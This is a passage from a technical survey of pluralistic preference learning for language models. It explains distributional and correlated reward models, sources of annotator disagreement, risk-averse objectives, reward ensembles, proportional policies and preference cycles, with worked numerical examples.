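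The table gives accuracy for a three-billion-parameter Llama model, with anchor labels from an AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The Bradley-Terry model was trained on the actual vote shares.

| Training data | Benchmark | Bradley-Terry | Mean-and-variance | Mean-and-variance with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | RewardBench | 71.7% | 73.2% | 80.4% |
| MultiPref | PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.7% | 58.2% |
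| HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 79.4% | 78.7% | 83.8% |
| HelpSteer3 | PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 61.4% |

The anchors added five to seven points on RewardBench but about one point or less on PPE-P. The Bradley-Terry model still scored higher on PPE-P when the models were trained on MultiPref. With a smaller model, training with half of the anchor labels gave nearly the same RewardBench accuracy as training with all of them. In a simulation with known values, the method recovered both the means and the spreads. None of the tests on real data involved comparing the predicted spreads with repeated human ratings, so it remains unclear whether the spreads match real disagreement.

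### Values that rise and fall together

Anchor labels describe one response at a time, so they don't show how people's opinions of different responses are related. DPL treats the values of two responses as independent, so it can predict a 75% majority even when everyone prefers the same response.

A model could include a correlation between the values people assign to responses A and B, but one win rate can't determine it. Suppose that A's mean value is 1 higher than B's and that 84% of people choose A. If the values are normally distributed, their difference has a standard deviation of 1. The two values could be independent, with standard deviations of about 0.7 each. They could also have standard deviations of 5 each and a correlation of 0.98, in which case people disagree strongly about how good both responses are but much less about the gap between them.

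In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove that for any three or more options with normally distributed values, infinitely many combinations of means and correlations predict exactly the same pairwise choices, so collecting more pairs can't distinguish between them. Asking people to choose the best of three options helps. The table shows this for three options with the same mean and spread, where C's value is unrelated to the other two.

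| Values of A and B | Every pair | A best of three | B best of three | C best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost identical | 50–50 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Unrelated | 50–50 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Opposite | 50–50 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |

When A and B are almost identical, the people who like them split their votes between the two. When A and B are opposites, nearly everyone likes one of them, so C does badly.

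The general proof starts from the fact that the chance that people rank the options i, j, k in that order equals the chance that j beats k minus the chance that j beats both i and k. Pairwise and best-of-three choices therefore give the probability of every ranking of three options, and those probabilities determine the means and correlations within each triple. Triples that share a pair can then be put on a common scale. Choices of any kind cannot reveal some differences between people, such as some people liking every response more than others do, because the extra liking cancels out of every choice.

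The number of choices needed grows roughly with the square of the number of options, because every pair has to appear often enough. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that no method can do much better than this growth rate. Their guarantee also depends on the probability of the rarest ranking of any three options. If that probability is 10%, the bound contains a factor of 10²⁴, so it is far too loose for a developer to use in deciding how many choices to collect.

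In one set of tests, a model was given one person's ranking of four items and had to predict which of two further items the person would prefer. On artificial data with equal means and strong correlations, a model trained on best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time, while one trained on pairs did no better than guessing. The gains were smaller on real data. On sushi rankings, the best-of-three model was right 68% of the time, the pairwise model 65%, and a simpler model that ignores correlations 66%. On the most frequently rated Netflix films, the best-of-three and simpler models were both right 61% of the time, and the pairwise model 56%. Some items are popular with nearly everyone, so average preferences already predict many of the choices that correlations could predict.

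Correlations between preferences can still change what a developer should offer. For a menu of two kinds of sushi, the simpler model picked fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which tend to please the same people. The best-of-three model replaced fatty tuna with sea urchin, which divides people and appeals to those who care less for tuna.

### Finding groups with a third response

Three-way choices can also distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. Suppose half of all people like long summaries, valuing a long one at 2, a medium one at 0 and a short one at −2. The other half have the opposite values. Every pairwise comparison then splits 50–50, as it would if nobody cared about length. If people choose among all three, 44% pick the long summary, 12% the medium one and 44% the short one. Indifferent people would pick each a third of the time.

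*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses this kind of symmetry to prove that pairwise choices cannot determine how preferences vary across a population. It then applies a 2012 econometrics theorem by Jeremy Fox and colleagues to show that, with three or more options, one choice from each of an unlimited number of people determines the whole distribution of preferences. The theorem assumes that a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style, and that only the weights differ between people. It also requires that the responses vary enough in those features and that the responses people see do not depend on their preferences.

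Pairwise choices can also reveal disagreement if each person makes enough of them. But the number of choices needed grows with the number of features, and a language model's internal representation may have thousands.

The EM-DPO algorithm looks for a fixed number of groups of annotators and trains one policy for each. It alternates between estimating how likely each annotator is to belong to each group and training each group's policy with DPO, weighting every annotator's choices by that probability. Suppose there are two equally large groups, and an annotator has made two choices. The first group's policy gives those choices probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, and the second's gives them 0.4 and 0.5. The products are 0.56 and 0.20, so the annotator has a 74% chance of belonging to the first group. Their choices then count 74% towards the first policy and 26% towards the second.

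The researchers tested EM-DPO on three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one choice from each simulated user. For each personality, they measured the accuracy of the policy that suited it best. Three-way choices gave 58.4% accuracy for both opposites, compared with 51.5% and 55.0% for pairs. For the third personality, pairs did slightly better, at 65.1% to 63.4%. Some of the gain may come from the fact that a three-way choice contains two pairwise results. Policies trained on more data with the true group labels reached 71% to 77%, so EM-DPO was far from fully recovering the groups.

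A second test used pairwise choices from simulated survey respondents in four countries, with 32 questions each. EM-DPO predicted choices better than ordinary DPO for Britain and Pakistan, but worse for Indonesia and Mexico. The method's results depend on its starting point, and real preferences may not fall into a few distinct groups.

### Three meanings of an even split

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) distinguishes three explanations for a split vote. People may be inconsistent, so that anyone might choose either response on a given day. They may be divided into two groups, with half always choosing A and half always choosing B. Or they may have no preference and pick at random because they have to answer.

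Lopsided votes are ambiguous too. A 73–27 split could arise if 46% of people always prefer A and the other 54% have no preference and choose at random.

Two changes to data collection separate these cases: asking the same person the same question twice, and letting people decline to choose.

| Reason for a 50–50 split | Two different people disagree | One person gives two different answers | People decline to choose, if allowed |
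|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent choices | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| A divided public | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| No preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

In a mixed case, where two different people disagree 50% of the time and one person contradicts themselves 20% of the time, the 30-point difference comes from lasting disagreement between people. Saravanan and colleagues double this difference so that it runs from 0, when all the disagreement comes from inconsistency, to 1, when people are evenly split and never change their choices.

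How a developer should handle disagreement depends on its cause. The developer can average out inconsistent choices, but may want to give different people different responses when the public is divided. When many people have no preference, it may be better to ask a more precise question or have the system decline to judge. The researchers prove that developers cannot reliably determine which of these to do from any test based on anonymous forced choices.

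Measuring the causes of disagreement on a single question takes a lot of data. Suppose each measure lies 0.1 from the threshold at which the developer would act differently, and the developer accepts a 5% chance of error. The paper's guarantee then requires about 61,000 ordinary labels, 15,000 pairs of repeated labels and 960 labels with an option to decline. Such guarantees are cautious, and in simulations with clearer differences, 512 ordinary labels and at most 64 of each of the other two kinds were enough to reliably choose the right action. All the tests used artificial data that matched the theory.

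The theory assumes that only stable preferences link a person's first and second answers. People who remember their first answer may just repeat it, which would look like lasting disagreement. Leaving time between the questions would probably help. Lasting disagreement may also come from people making the same mistake twice, and Saravanan and colleagues don't claim that all of it deserves to be preserved.

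### Keeping track of who answered

A developer may be able to avoid repeated questions by recording which choices came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues train a model on pairs of comparisons, each pair answered by one person, to predict how often someone who makes one choice also makes another. They then give the model the same comparison twice to estimate what repeated labels would have shown.

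Suppose half of people choose A 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time. A randomly chosen person would pick A twice in a row 41% of the time, compared with 25% if everyone chose A half the time. The difference, 0.16, is the variance of people's choice probabilities. Dividing it by the squared slope of the logistic curve at its midpoint gives an estimate of how much the reward gap varies between people. The estimate here is 2.6, but the true variance is 4.8, so the method can badly understate strong disagreement.

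The variance estimate can be used to correct a bias in DPO. If half of all people have a reward gap of 0 between A and B and half have a gap of 2, about 69% of choices favour A, compared with 73% if everyone had the average gap of 1. Ordinary DPO would infer a gap of only 0.8 from that 69%. The corrected loss lowers the predicted share by an amount that grows with the estimated variance, so the policy can learn the true average gap. In a simulation with three groups, DPO favoured compromise responses that had lower average rewards, while the corrected version favoured the better ones. A stronger correction than the theory suggests worked even better, perhaps because the variance estimate is too low.

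If every group labels every comparison, a developer can recover the optimal policy exactly by keeping only the comparisons on which all groups agree. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the log odds of everyone choosing A versus everyone choosing B equal the sum of the groups' reward gaps between A and B, which is the average gap times the number of groups. DPO can therefore learn the average gap from unanimous choices after a change of scale.

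Training only on comparisons where every group agrees can discard most of the data. If ten groups each choose at random, only about one comparison in 500 is unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, any loss that trains a policy directly and reaches the right answer must ignore every comparison on which the groups disagree. To use those comparisons, a developer can train a reward model for each group, average their scores and use the averages to relabel the data for DPO.

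The researchers tested the unanimous-choice method with Llama 3 8B and three simulated groups who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The trained policy's implicit reward agreed with the true average on 71.7% of test comparisons, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. But they drew new labels for each comparison until all the groups agreed, so the test didn't account for the data that would be lost by discarding disagreements.

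### Strength of preference from response times

People don't report how strongly they feel in any of these methods. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) infers it from side information, such as how long a person took to choose, since people often decide faster when their preference is stronger. Some people are faster than others, so ResponseRank compares times only within a group of similar choices, such as those made by one annotator.

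One method ranks each group's comparisons from the fastest choice to the slowest and trains the reward model to give faster choices a larger gap between the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. It adds an imaginary comparison with a gap of 0 at the bottom of the ranking, so that training also favors a higher reward for the chosen response. The method computes a ranking's probability as if each comparison were drawn in turn from those left, with a probability proportional to exp(gap).

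Suppose an annotator made one choice in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3. If the model gives these choices reward gaps of 1.7 and 0.5, the faster one has a 67% probability of ranking first. The slower one then has a 62% probability of ranking above the imaginary comparison, which has a gap of zero, so the whole ranking has a probability of 42%. Swapping the gaps would lower this to 17%, but wouldn't change a Bradley-Terry loss, which ignores response times. When a group contains only one comparison, ResponseRank's loss is identical to the Bradley-Terry loss, so a developer can mix data with and without response times.

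On artificial data, ResponseRank matched a Bradley-Terry model's results using 61% to 83% as many comparisons. Shuffling the response times removed the gain, which suggests that it came from the times. These times were simulated, however, and real ones also depend on the length of the text and on distractions. The language model experiments used agreement between annotators as the signal of preference strength. Agreement is a poor measure of strength when people are divided, because an even split counts as a weak preference even if both sides feel strongly.

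ResponseRank also fits one reward function for everyone. In the college-aid example, response times might show that the grant matters more to a poorer student than most other topics do. But ranking each student's choices separately can't show whether the poorer student wants the grant more than a richer student wants to avoid it.

The remedies differ in cost and in what they leave unknown:

| Extra information | Extra cost | What remains unknown |
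|---|---|---|
| Annotator identity | Little, if the developer already has it | The exact average preference |
| Response times | Little | Whose strong preferences matter more |
| An option to decline | Fewer definite choices | Whether the remaining split is lasting |
| A third response | About half as much reading again | Any liking that applies to all responses |
| The same question again | A second label with no new material | Whether a lasting difference is taste or error |
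| Labels from every group | One label per group, many of them unused | Differences within each group |

### When people miss the difference

All these remedies rely on people noticing what matters in the responses. Xing models a choice between two responses as

log odds = default leaning + attention × true gap.

Attention here measures how much of the true gap influences the choice. When attention is low, as with a subtle error, even a large gap produces a nearly even vote.

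Compensating for low attention takes many more labels, because the information in each one shrinks with the square of attention. Suppose the true gap is 1, there is no default leaning, and a developer wants to identify the better response with at most a 10% chance of being wrong. This takes at least three labels when attention is 1, more than 250 when it is 0.1, and more than 25,000 when it is 0.01. If attention is zero because nobody notices the error, no number of labels is enough.

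Developers who choose which comparisons to label often look for close calls, since the Bradley-Terry formula implies that labels are most informative when the vote is hardest to predict. Xing's model shows how this can go wrong when a vote splits 50–50 because nobody noticed the difference between the responses. Such a vote provides no information about which response is better.

Asking annotators the same question again would not expose the problem. An annotator who misses the error may choose differently the second time, so the developer would attribute the split to inconsistency and conclude that the responses are about equally good. Response times could be misleading, since an annotator who quickly picks the more fluent answer would appear to prefer it strongly. Xing argues for helping people notice such differences, and proposes experiments on whether more time, better access to information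 or AI assistance makes their choices more informative.

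## Choosing one policy from a distribution of rewards

Policy training usually maximises one number per response, so a developer who has learned a distribution of rewards must summarise it or train several policies. When the distribution reflects disagreement between people, the choice of summary determines how much each person's values count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes maximising average reward across types of user as a utilitarian choice. More cautious summaries give extra weight to the people a response serves worst.

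### Mean, quantile and tail average

Let Z be the value of a response in a randomly chosen context. The simplest summary is the mean, E[Z]. A lower quantile, also called value at risk, is

VaR_α = the smallest z for which P(Z ≤ z) ≥ α.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of Z over the worst share α of contexts. It can also be written as

CVaR_α = max over c of (c − E[max(c − Z, 0)] / α),

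which is convenient for training because a developer can estimate it from samples. The best c is the quantile itself, and the second term subtracts the typical shortfall below it.

The table sets α to 10%. J and S are the earlier pair of responses with normally distributed values.

| Response | Mean | 10th percentile | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| J: mean 1, standard deviation 2 | 1 | −1.56 | −2.51 |
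| S: mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.14 | −0.38 |
| Worth 1 in 95% of contexts and −20 in 5% | −0.05 | 1 | −9.5 |

The third response has an excellent 10th percentile because the harm is less than 10% likely. Changing −20 to −2,000 would not affect that percentile, but it would make the CVaR far worse.

CVaR can also apply to variation between responses instead of between people. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method by Chaudhary and colleagues that gives each response a scalar reward and maximises the average over the policy's worst responses. This discourages a policy from occasionally writing something terrible, but it doesn't account for disagreement between people. If a response has a scalar reward of 5 because half of people value it at 10 and half at 0, the method treats it like a response that everyone values at 5.

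*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies caution to a separate measure of cost. Limiting the average cost can allow a few catastrophic responses if the others become safer. The paper's constraint instead requires the new policy to be no more likely than a reference policy to exceed any given level of cost. A weighted version lets the developer emphasize the tail more.

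### Caution in two cases

Risk aversion works well when a low value indicates harm. Suppose half of the annotators judge helpfulness and value a harmful answer at 4, while the other half judge harmlessness and value it at −2. Both halves value a refusal at 0.5. The harmful answer has the higher mean, 1 against 0.5, but the refusal is far better at the 10th percentile, 0.5 against −2. Risk-averse DPL relied on this pattern to lower its jailbreak rate.

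In the college-aid example, by contrast, including the grant information has the higher mean reward, 1.2 versus 0, because it is worth 10 to the poorer 20% of students and −1 to everyone else. Leaving it out has the higher worst value and the higher value at every quantile up to the 80th percentile. CVaR would be higher for including it only if the average covered more than the lowest-reward 88% of contexts. Risk aversion therefore does not solve the problem that Siththaranjan and colleagues used to motivate DPL.

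The cautious answer also depends on the absolute value people place on each option, which cannot be inferred from their choices. Suppose that, for poorer students, seeing the information is worth 0 and missing it is worth −10. The gap is still 10, so they would make the same choices, and the two options' means would still differ by 1.2. But the worst value is now −1 with the information and −10 without it, so a cautious policy would include it. Measuring each person's loss relative to their own favourite option removes this ambiguity. Richer students lose 1 if the information is included and poorer students lose 10 if it is left out, so minimising the largest loss means including it. A developer would still need to know how strongly people feel, which cannot be learned from anonymous choices.

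The main objection to risk aversion is that it can give a minority a veto. With the 10th percentile, any group of more than 10% can block a response by disliking it enough. With CVaR, an even smaller group can block it if they dislike it strongly enough. The best reply is to apply risk aversion only to harm, as Chittepu and colleagues do with their separate cost function, and to settle matters of taste another way.

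### A policy that avoids uncertain rewards

*A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) also trains a risk-averse policy, but the spread of its rewards represents a shortage of data rather than disagreement. Its method, UA-PbRL, is meant for datasets in which people compared some segments much less often than others.

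The method first estimates each segment's chance of beating an average one. It describes this chance with a Beta distribution, whose two parameters act like counts of wins and losses. Suppose we start every segment with one imaginary win and one imaginary loss. A segment that won its only comparison and a segment that won 59 of 88 then both have an estimated chance of 67%, but the standard deviation is 0.24 for the first and 0.05 for the second.

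In practice, a neural network estimates these counts. An update rule combines them with the recorded choices to adjust sampled rewards, and a reward model learns a mean and standard deviation for each step. The researchers prove that the rule converges to the same answer from any starting point if a best answer exists. Running it to convergence would therefore remove the spread, so they stop after a fixed number of rounds and use the remaining variation as a rough signal of uncertainty. The algorithm then estimates the distribution of total future reward and trains a policy to maximise that distribution's CVaR at 10%.

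In most of the tests, a simulated robot could take a short route through a region where random noise disturbed its movements, or a longer route around it. The table shows the results for a four-legged robot. "Worst 10%" is the average reward over the worst tenth of attempts.

| Method | Mean reward | Worst 10% | Steps in risky region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | −1,815 | −3,092 | 58 |
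| Contrastive preference learning | −1,819 | −2,804 | 46 |
| UA-PbRL, maximising the mean | −1,768 | −2,635 | 53 |
| UA-PbRL, maximising CVaR | −1,896 | −2,215 | 22 |

The two UA-PbRL rows differ only in what the policy maximises, so the choice of summary explains most of the drop in risky steps. Making the policy more cautious by lowering the risk level from 10% to 5% reduced risky steps only slightly, to 19, and worsened both the mean and the worst 10% of attempts.

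Xu and colleagues also used human choices about walking and running robots, with random penalties for leaning too far or moving too fast. UA-PbRL had the highest worst-10% reward on all four datasets and the highest mean reward on three.

In the main tests of UA-PbRL, danger and scarce data went together by design. Noise made routes through the risky region more varied, so people compared each one less often. A safe but unusual route would look just as uncertain, and the policy would needlessly avoid it. UA-PbRL wouldn't help with the college-aid example either, because more comparisons would make the model more confident in the majority's choice.

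One language-model test compared policies trained with ordinary RLHF, risk-averse DPL and UA-PbRL. GPT-4o judged each trained model against its starting point on 280 potentially harmful prompts, giving priority to safety. With Llama 3 8B, the win rates were 59.3% for RLHF, 62.9% for DPL and 65.7% for UA-PbRL. DPL and UA-PbRL differed by eight prompts in this test and by one with a smaller model. Safety took priority in all the preference labels, so they contained little hidden disagreement for DPL to detect.

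### Several rewards that match the split

A developer can also keep several reward functions and train a policy for each. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, look for a small weighted set, or ensemble, that reproduces how people divide. If reward function rⱼ has weight wⱼ, the ensemble's support for y over y′ is

S(y, y′) = the sum of wⱼ over all j for which rⱼ(y) > rⱼ(y′).

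The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average squared difference between S(y, y′) and the share of people who prefer y to y′ is at most ε. For example, if 73% of people prefer A to B, reward functions with a total weight of about 73% should rank A higher.

The number of reward functions needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the size of the population. If each reward function copies the ranking of one of k people picked at random, the average squared error from sampling is at most 1/(4k). Some ensemble of 25 reward functions therefore achieves an ε of 0.01, which is a typical error of 10 percentage points. The proof shows only that such an ensemble exists. Nobody has each person's full ranking to copy, and the researchers prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with known vote shares.

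Their practical method builds the ensemble one model at a time. Each new reward model learns to predict the error left by the previous ones, and the algorithm then readjusts all the weights. Training requires several votes on each pair but no record of who cast them.

The experiments tested ensembles of up to eight Llama 3 8B reward models on four datasets. On new prompts, two to four models were enough to match the vote shares better than any single ranking could, and the gains tapered off at around six. A single ranking is a weak baseline because it counts as predicting 100% support for one response in every pair. A Bradley-Terry model can predict intermediate shares, such as 73%, but the experiments did not include one. The ensemble adds a set of distinct rankings, each of which could be used to train its own policy. The researchers checked that the rankings differed but did not train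 the policies.

Some of these rankings might be extreme. Halpern and colleagues prove that removing outliers does limited damage to calibration, but the guarantee is weak on contested questions. If the majority side averages 74% of judgments, every reward function disagrees with at least 26% of individual judgments. The theorem then allows up to half of the ensemble's weight to go to functions that disagree with people more than 78% of the time.

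The ensemble can show users several answers, let them choose a policy, or pick a policy at random in proportion to its weight. One objection to random picks is that the system will give the same user opposite answers on different days. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that no individual user experiences the match between a population's views and the full set of outputs. Random picks also satisfy fewer people than always giving the majority's response. With a 73–27 split, they give people the response they prefer 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²), compared with 73% for the majority's response.

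Halpern and colleagues recommend picking a policy at random mainly for creative work, where variety is valuable, and suggest that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested issues. For most other uses, letting people choose a policy seems better because it keeps the system consistent for each user.

Choosing which few reward functions to keep is also a question of fairness. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) treats this choice as a problem of proportional representation and proposes three axioms for it.

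### Inferring one user's reward

Variational preference learning (VPL), the method by Poddar and colleagues that beat DPL at predicting individual users' choices, works out which reward a user has from a few of their earlier choices. An encoder turns those choices into a normal distribution q over a hidden vector z, which represents the user's tastes. The reward model takes both the response and z as input. If the user preferred A to B in another comparison, training maximises the average of

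log σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z)) − KL(q ‖ p),

where p is the distribution of z assumed before seeing any choices. The first term rewards correct predictions, and the second keeps the encoder from inferring more about the user than their choices justify.

The scale of the learned rewards can vary widely between users, which makes it hard to train one policy for all of them. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace each outcome's reward with the average probability that the user would prefer it to other outcomes in the data, which is in effect a Borda count for each user. The policy also receives z, so it can adapt to a new user without retraining.

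VPL can select the questions whose answers should reveal most about z. In a simulated test, this gave the same performance with half as many questions. VPL still predicted preferences better than a Bradley-Terry model when a quarter of a user's answers were flipped. When half were flipped, the answers carried no information and the two did equally well.

VPL's advantage was smaller with more types of user. With four simulated users who cared about different qualities, it was right 61.5% of the time, against 53.5% for Bradley-Terry. All the language tests used simulated users answering questions from a fixed pool. Real users might be less consistent, and their tastes might not resemble those of anyone in the training data.

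The main objection to VPL is that it needs personal data. The developer must know which training choices came from the same person, and each new user has to reveal some preferences. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller et al., 2026) removes the first requirement. Its method, P3L, learns the main directions in which preferences vary from anonymous choices, then uses a new user's answers to a few questions to place them along those directions. In simulated control tasks, P3L adapted to users unlike those in the training data. New users still have to answer questions, but a developer could ask permission and discard the answers afterwards.

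### Policies that no other policy dominates

POPL, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues' method of filtering candidates through the recorded choices in random order, can search for policies as well as reward functions. A policy passes a comparison if it gives the preferred segment's actions a higher total log-probability than the rejected segment's. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy passes all the comparisons it passes and at least one more. The researchers argue that, without noise, the best policy for each group is Pareto-optimal, so the search can find these policies without information about who belongs to which group.

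After each round of filtering, the search makes small random changes to the remaining candidates. In a grid world where one group wanted a robot to use the top door and the other the bottom door, POPL found policies for both groups, while a baseline that trained many versions of a contrastive policy found them for only one. With simulated robot arms, where one group valued speed and the other slow, safe movement, POPL tended to find better policies for each group and better compromises between them.

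However, Pareto-optimality is a weak requirement. Suppose one group wants the top door and fast movement, and the other wants the bottom door and slow movement. A policy that uses the top door slowly is also Pareto-optimal, because changing either behavior would make it fail comparisons that it now passes. Ten independent disagreements like this give 1,024 Pareto-optimal combinations, only two of which fully suit either group. The order of the choices is another risk, because a careless early label can eliminate good candidates.

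POPL only has to supply candidate policies. Repeating the search with the labels in different orders limits the damage from any one label, and a few choices from a user can then identify a suitable policy. In one simple test, this worked with a set of choices 2% the size of the training data. POPL therefore avoids user data in training but needs it to choose a policy for someone.

### Probability in proportion to support

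Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, train a single policy but make it divide its responses among groups according to their size. A group consists of everyone with the same favourite response. Anonymous pairwise choices do not reveal the size of each group, but they do set an upper limit. Everyone whose favourite is y prefers it to every rival, so the group can be no larger than

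u(y) = the lowest share of people who prefer y to any one rival.

The policy gives each response a probability equal to its limit, u(y), divided by the sum of all the limits. In Xing's example, the limits are 0.60 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.12 for C. They add up to 1.12, so the policy gives A about 54%, B 36% and C 11%. Each response's probability is at least 1/1.12, or 89%, of the share of people who like it best.

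The method satisfies four axioms:

- **Monotonicity:** moving a response up in people's rankings never lowers its probability.
- **Pareto efficiency:** if everyone prefers one response to another, the policy favours it.
- **Population-proportional alignment:** the probability of each group's favourite is at least some positive fraction of the group's share of the population.
- **Population-bounded manipulability:** whatever a group reports, the probability of its favourite stays below a limit that depends on the group's true size, and reaches 100% only if the group is everyone.

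RLHF without a KL penalty and Nash policies both fail the last two axioms. But proportionality conflicts with majority rule, since no method can satisfy the third axiom and also always choose a response that beats every other head to head. Kim and colleagues let developers trade one for the other by multiplying each u(y) by exp(κu(y)). Raising κ shifts probability towards the response with the highest u(y).

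In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, RLHF's choice beat a random film 77.8% of the time, but some groups never got their favourite. With κ at 0, the proportional policy beat a random film only 59.9% of the time, but it chose each group's favourite with a probability of at least 49% of that group's share of the population. The results with language models were less clear. On a dataset with simulated groups that wanted different levels of expertise, the worst-served group got 14% of its share with the proportional method and 13% with direct preference optimisation.

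Part of this weakness is unavoidable. The researchers prove that, with M possible responses, no method based on pairwise choices can always guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share, or 20% for ten responses. The method also weights preferences by how many people hold them, regardless of how strongly. In the college-aid example, it would mention the grant 20% of the time whether the information was worth 3 or 10 to poorer students. And if 2% of people wanted dangerous advice, the method would give that advice some probability too, so a developer would need a separate safety rule.

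Any method that shares out influence is open to strategic reporting, in which a group lies to get more than its share. In the earlier example, 40% of annotators got B ranked first by falsely claiming to prefer C to A. Here, that lie would leave A's limit at 60% and B's at 40%, and no other lie could raise B's probability. In general, a group with a share w of the population can raise its favourite's probability to at most (w + 1)/2. This limit is loose, since it would allow a group of 20% to reach 60%, but in the film test lying raised the probability of a group's favourite by an average of only 0.09 percentage points under the proportional method with κ at 1, compared with 6.1 points under RLHF.

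## Cyclic preferences and models that compare without scoring

A group can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even if each of its members has a consistent ranking. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, give the classic example, the Condorcet paradox, in which three equally large groups rank three responses:

| Share of people | First | Second | Third |
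|---|---|---|---|
| One third | A | B | C |
| One third | B | C | A |
| One third | C | A | B |

Suppose two thirds of people prefer response A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each response wins half of its comparisons on average, so if all pairs are equally common in the data, a Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. Because the scores are equal, RLHF leaves the policy unchanged. If the reference policy answers A 80% of the time, the trained policy will too, even though most people prefer C to A.

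With uneven data, the fitted model can strongly predict the wrong preference. If nobody compared C with A, the fitted scores would put A 0.69 above B and B 0.69 above C, so the model would predict that 80% of people prefer A to C, when in fact 67% prefer C. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the policy RLHF produces from a cycle depends on which comparisons the dataset contains.

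Changing the formula that links scores to choices doesn't let scores represent a cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that, when there are no exact ties, some set of scores agrees with every majority if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. Checking responses three at a time is enough to detect a cycle, because any longer cycle includes three responses that form a cycle themselves. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

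DPO and CPL also give each item a single score, so they have the same limit.

### Cycles from reward distributions

Predicting a distribution removes the limit only for some distributions. DPL's mean-and-variance model can't produce a majority cycle, but its categorical model can. Suppose each response has three equally likely values:

| Response | Possible values | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
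| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

A's value is higher than B's in five of the nine combinations, since 9 beats all of B's values, and 2 and 4 each beat 1. Likewise, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9.

Such cycles can't be very strong, because when three values are drawn independently, the three winning probabilities in a cycle can't all exceed 62%. The categorical model therefore can't reproduce the two-thirds majorities of the Condorcet paradox. Real populations can have stronger cycles because the same person judges both responses, which makes the values dependent.

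The cycle also disappears when a developer trains a policy on the mean, since all three means are 5. Ranking responses by their lowest value puts C first, although B beats C. Any rule that reduces each distribution to one number either ties all three responses or contradicts one of the majorities.

### A vector for each response

A model can preserve a cycle only if it compares responses instead of scoring each one separately. One way is to show a language model two responses and train it to predict which one a person would choose. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, describe two drawbacks. The prediction can change when the responses swap places, and the model needs a separate run for every pair, or 4,950 runs for 100 responses.

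Their general preference model (GPM) needs only one run per response, which produces a vector. In the simplest version, the vector has two numbers, a and b, and the log odds that people prefer response i to response j are

s(i, j) = aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ.

This score is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping i and j reverses its sign, so the predicted chances that i beats j and that j beats i add up to 100%. If both vectors have length 1, the score is the sine of the anticlockwise angle from i to j.

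Suppose A, B and C have vectors of length 1 pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. The angle from A to B is 120 degrees, so the score is 0.87 and A beats B 70% of the time. The angles from B to C and from C to A are also 120 degrees, so B beats C and C beats A at the same rate. GPM can also multiply the score by a weight that depends on the prompt. A weight of 0.8 would reproduce the two-thirds majorities of the Condorcet paradox.

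The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which every vector has the form (r, 1), because the score is then rᵢ − rⱼ. Larger versions of GPM use several pairs of numbers, each in its own plane, and add the scores from all the planes. With enough planes, they can fit any set of pairwise probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues built four artificial cycles from UltraFeedback's ratings of qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. GPM predicted 100% of the choices, compared with 50% to 63% for a Bradley-Terry model. No set of scores can get more than two of the three comparisons in a cycle right. On RewardBench, GPM scored 82.3% and the Bradley-Terry model 74.9% with two billion parameters, and 91.9% and 90.6% with eight billion. These gains probably have little to do with cycles, because RewardBench consists of separate pairs with one correct choice each, which a scalar could in principle rank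 perfectly.

The gains didn't clearly carry over to policies. After three rounds of training with the larger reward models, the GPM policy beat GPT-4 Turbo on 41.5% of AlpacaEval 2 prompts, while the Bradley-Terry policy beat it on 38.6%. But the GPM policy's responses were much longer, averaging 3,249 tokens compared with 1,969. After a correction for length, its win rate was lower than the Bradley-Terry policy's, at 39.0% compared with 40.4%.

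### A policy that no other policy beats

A model that only compares responses doesn't give a policy a reward to maximise, so a developer needs another objective. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, treat training as a game between two policies. Each writes a response, and the policy whose response people prefer wins. The aim is to find

max over π of min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′),

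which is the policy with the best win rate against its toughest opponent. This is a Nash equilibrium of the game, and no other policy beats it more than half the time.

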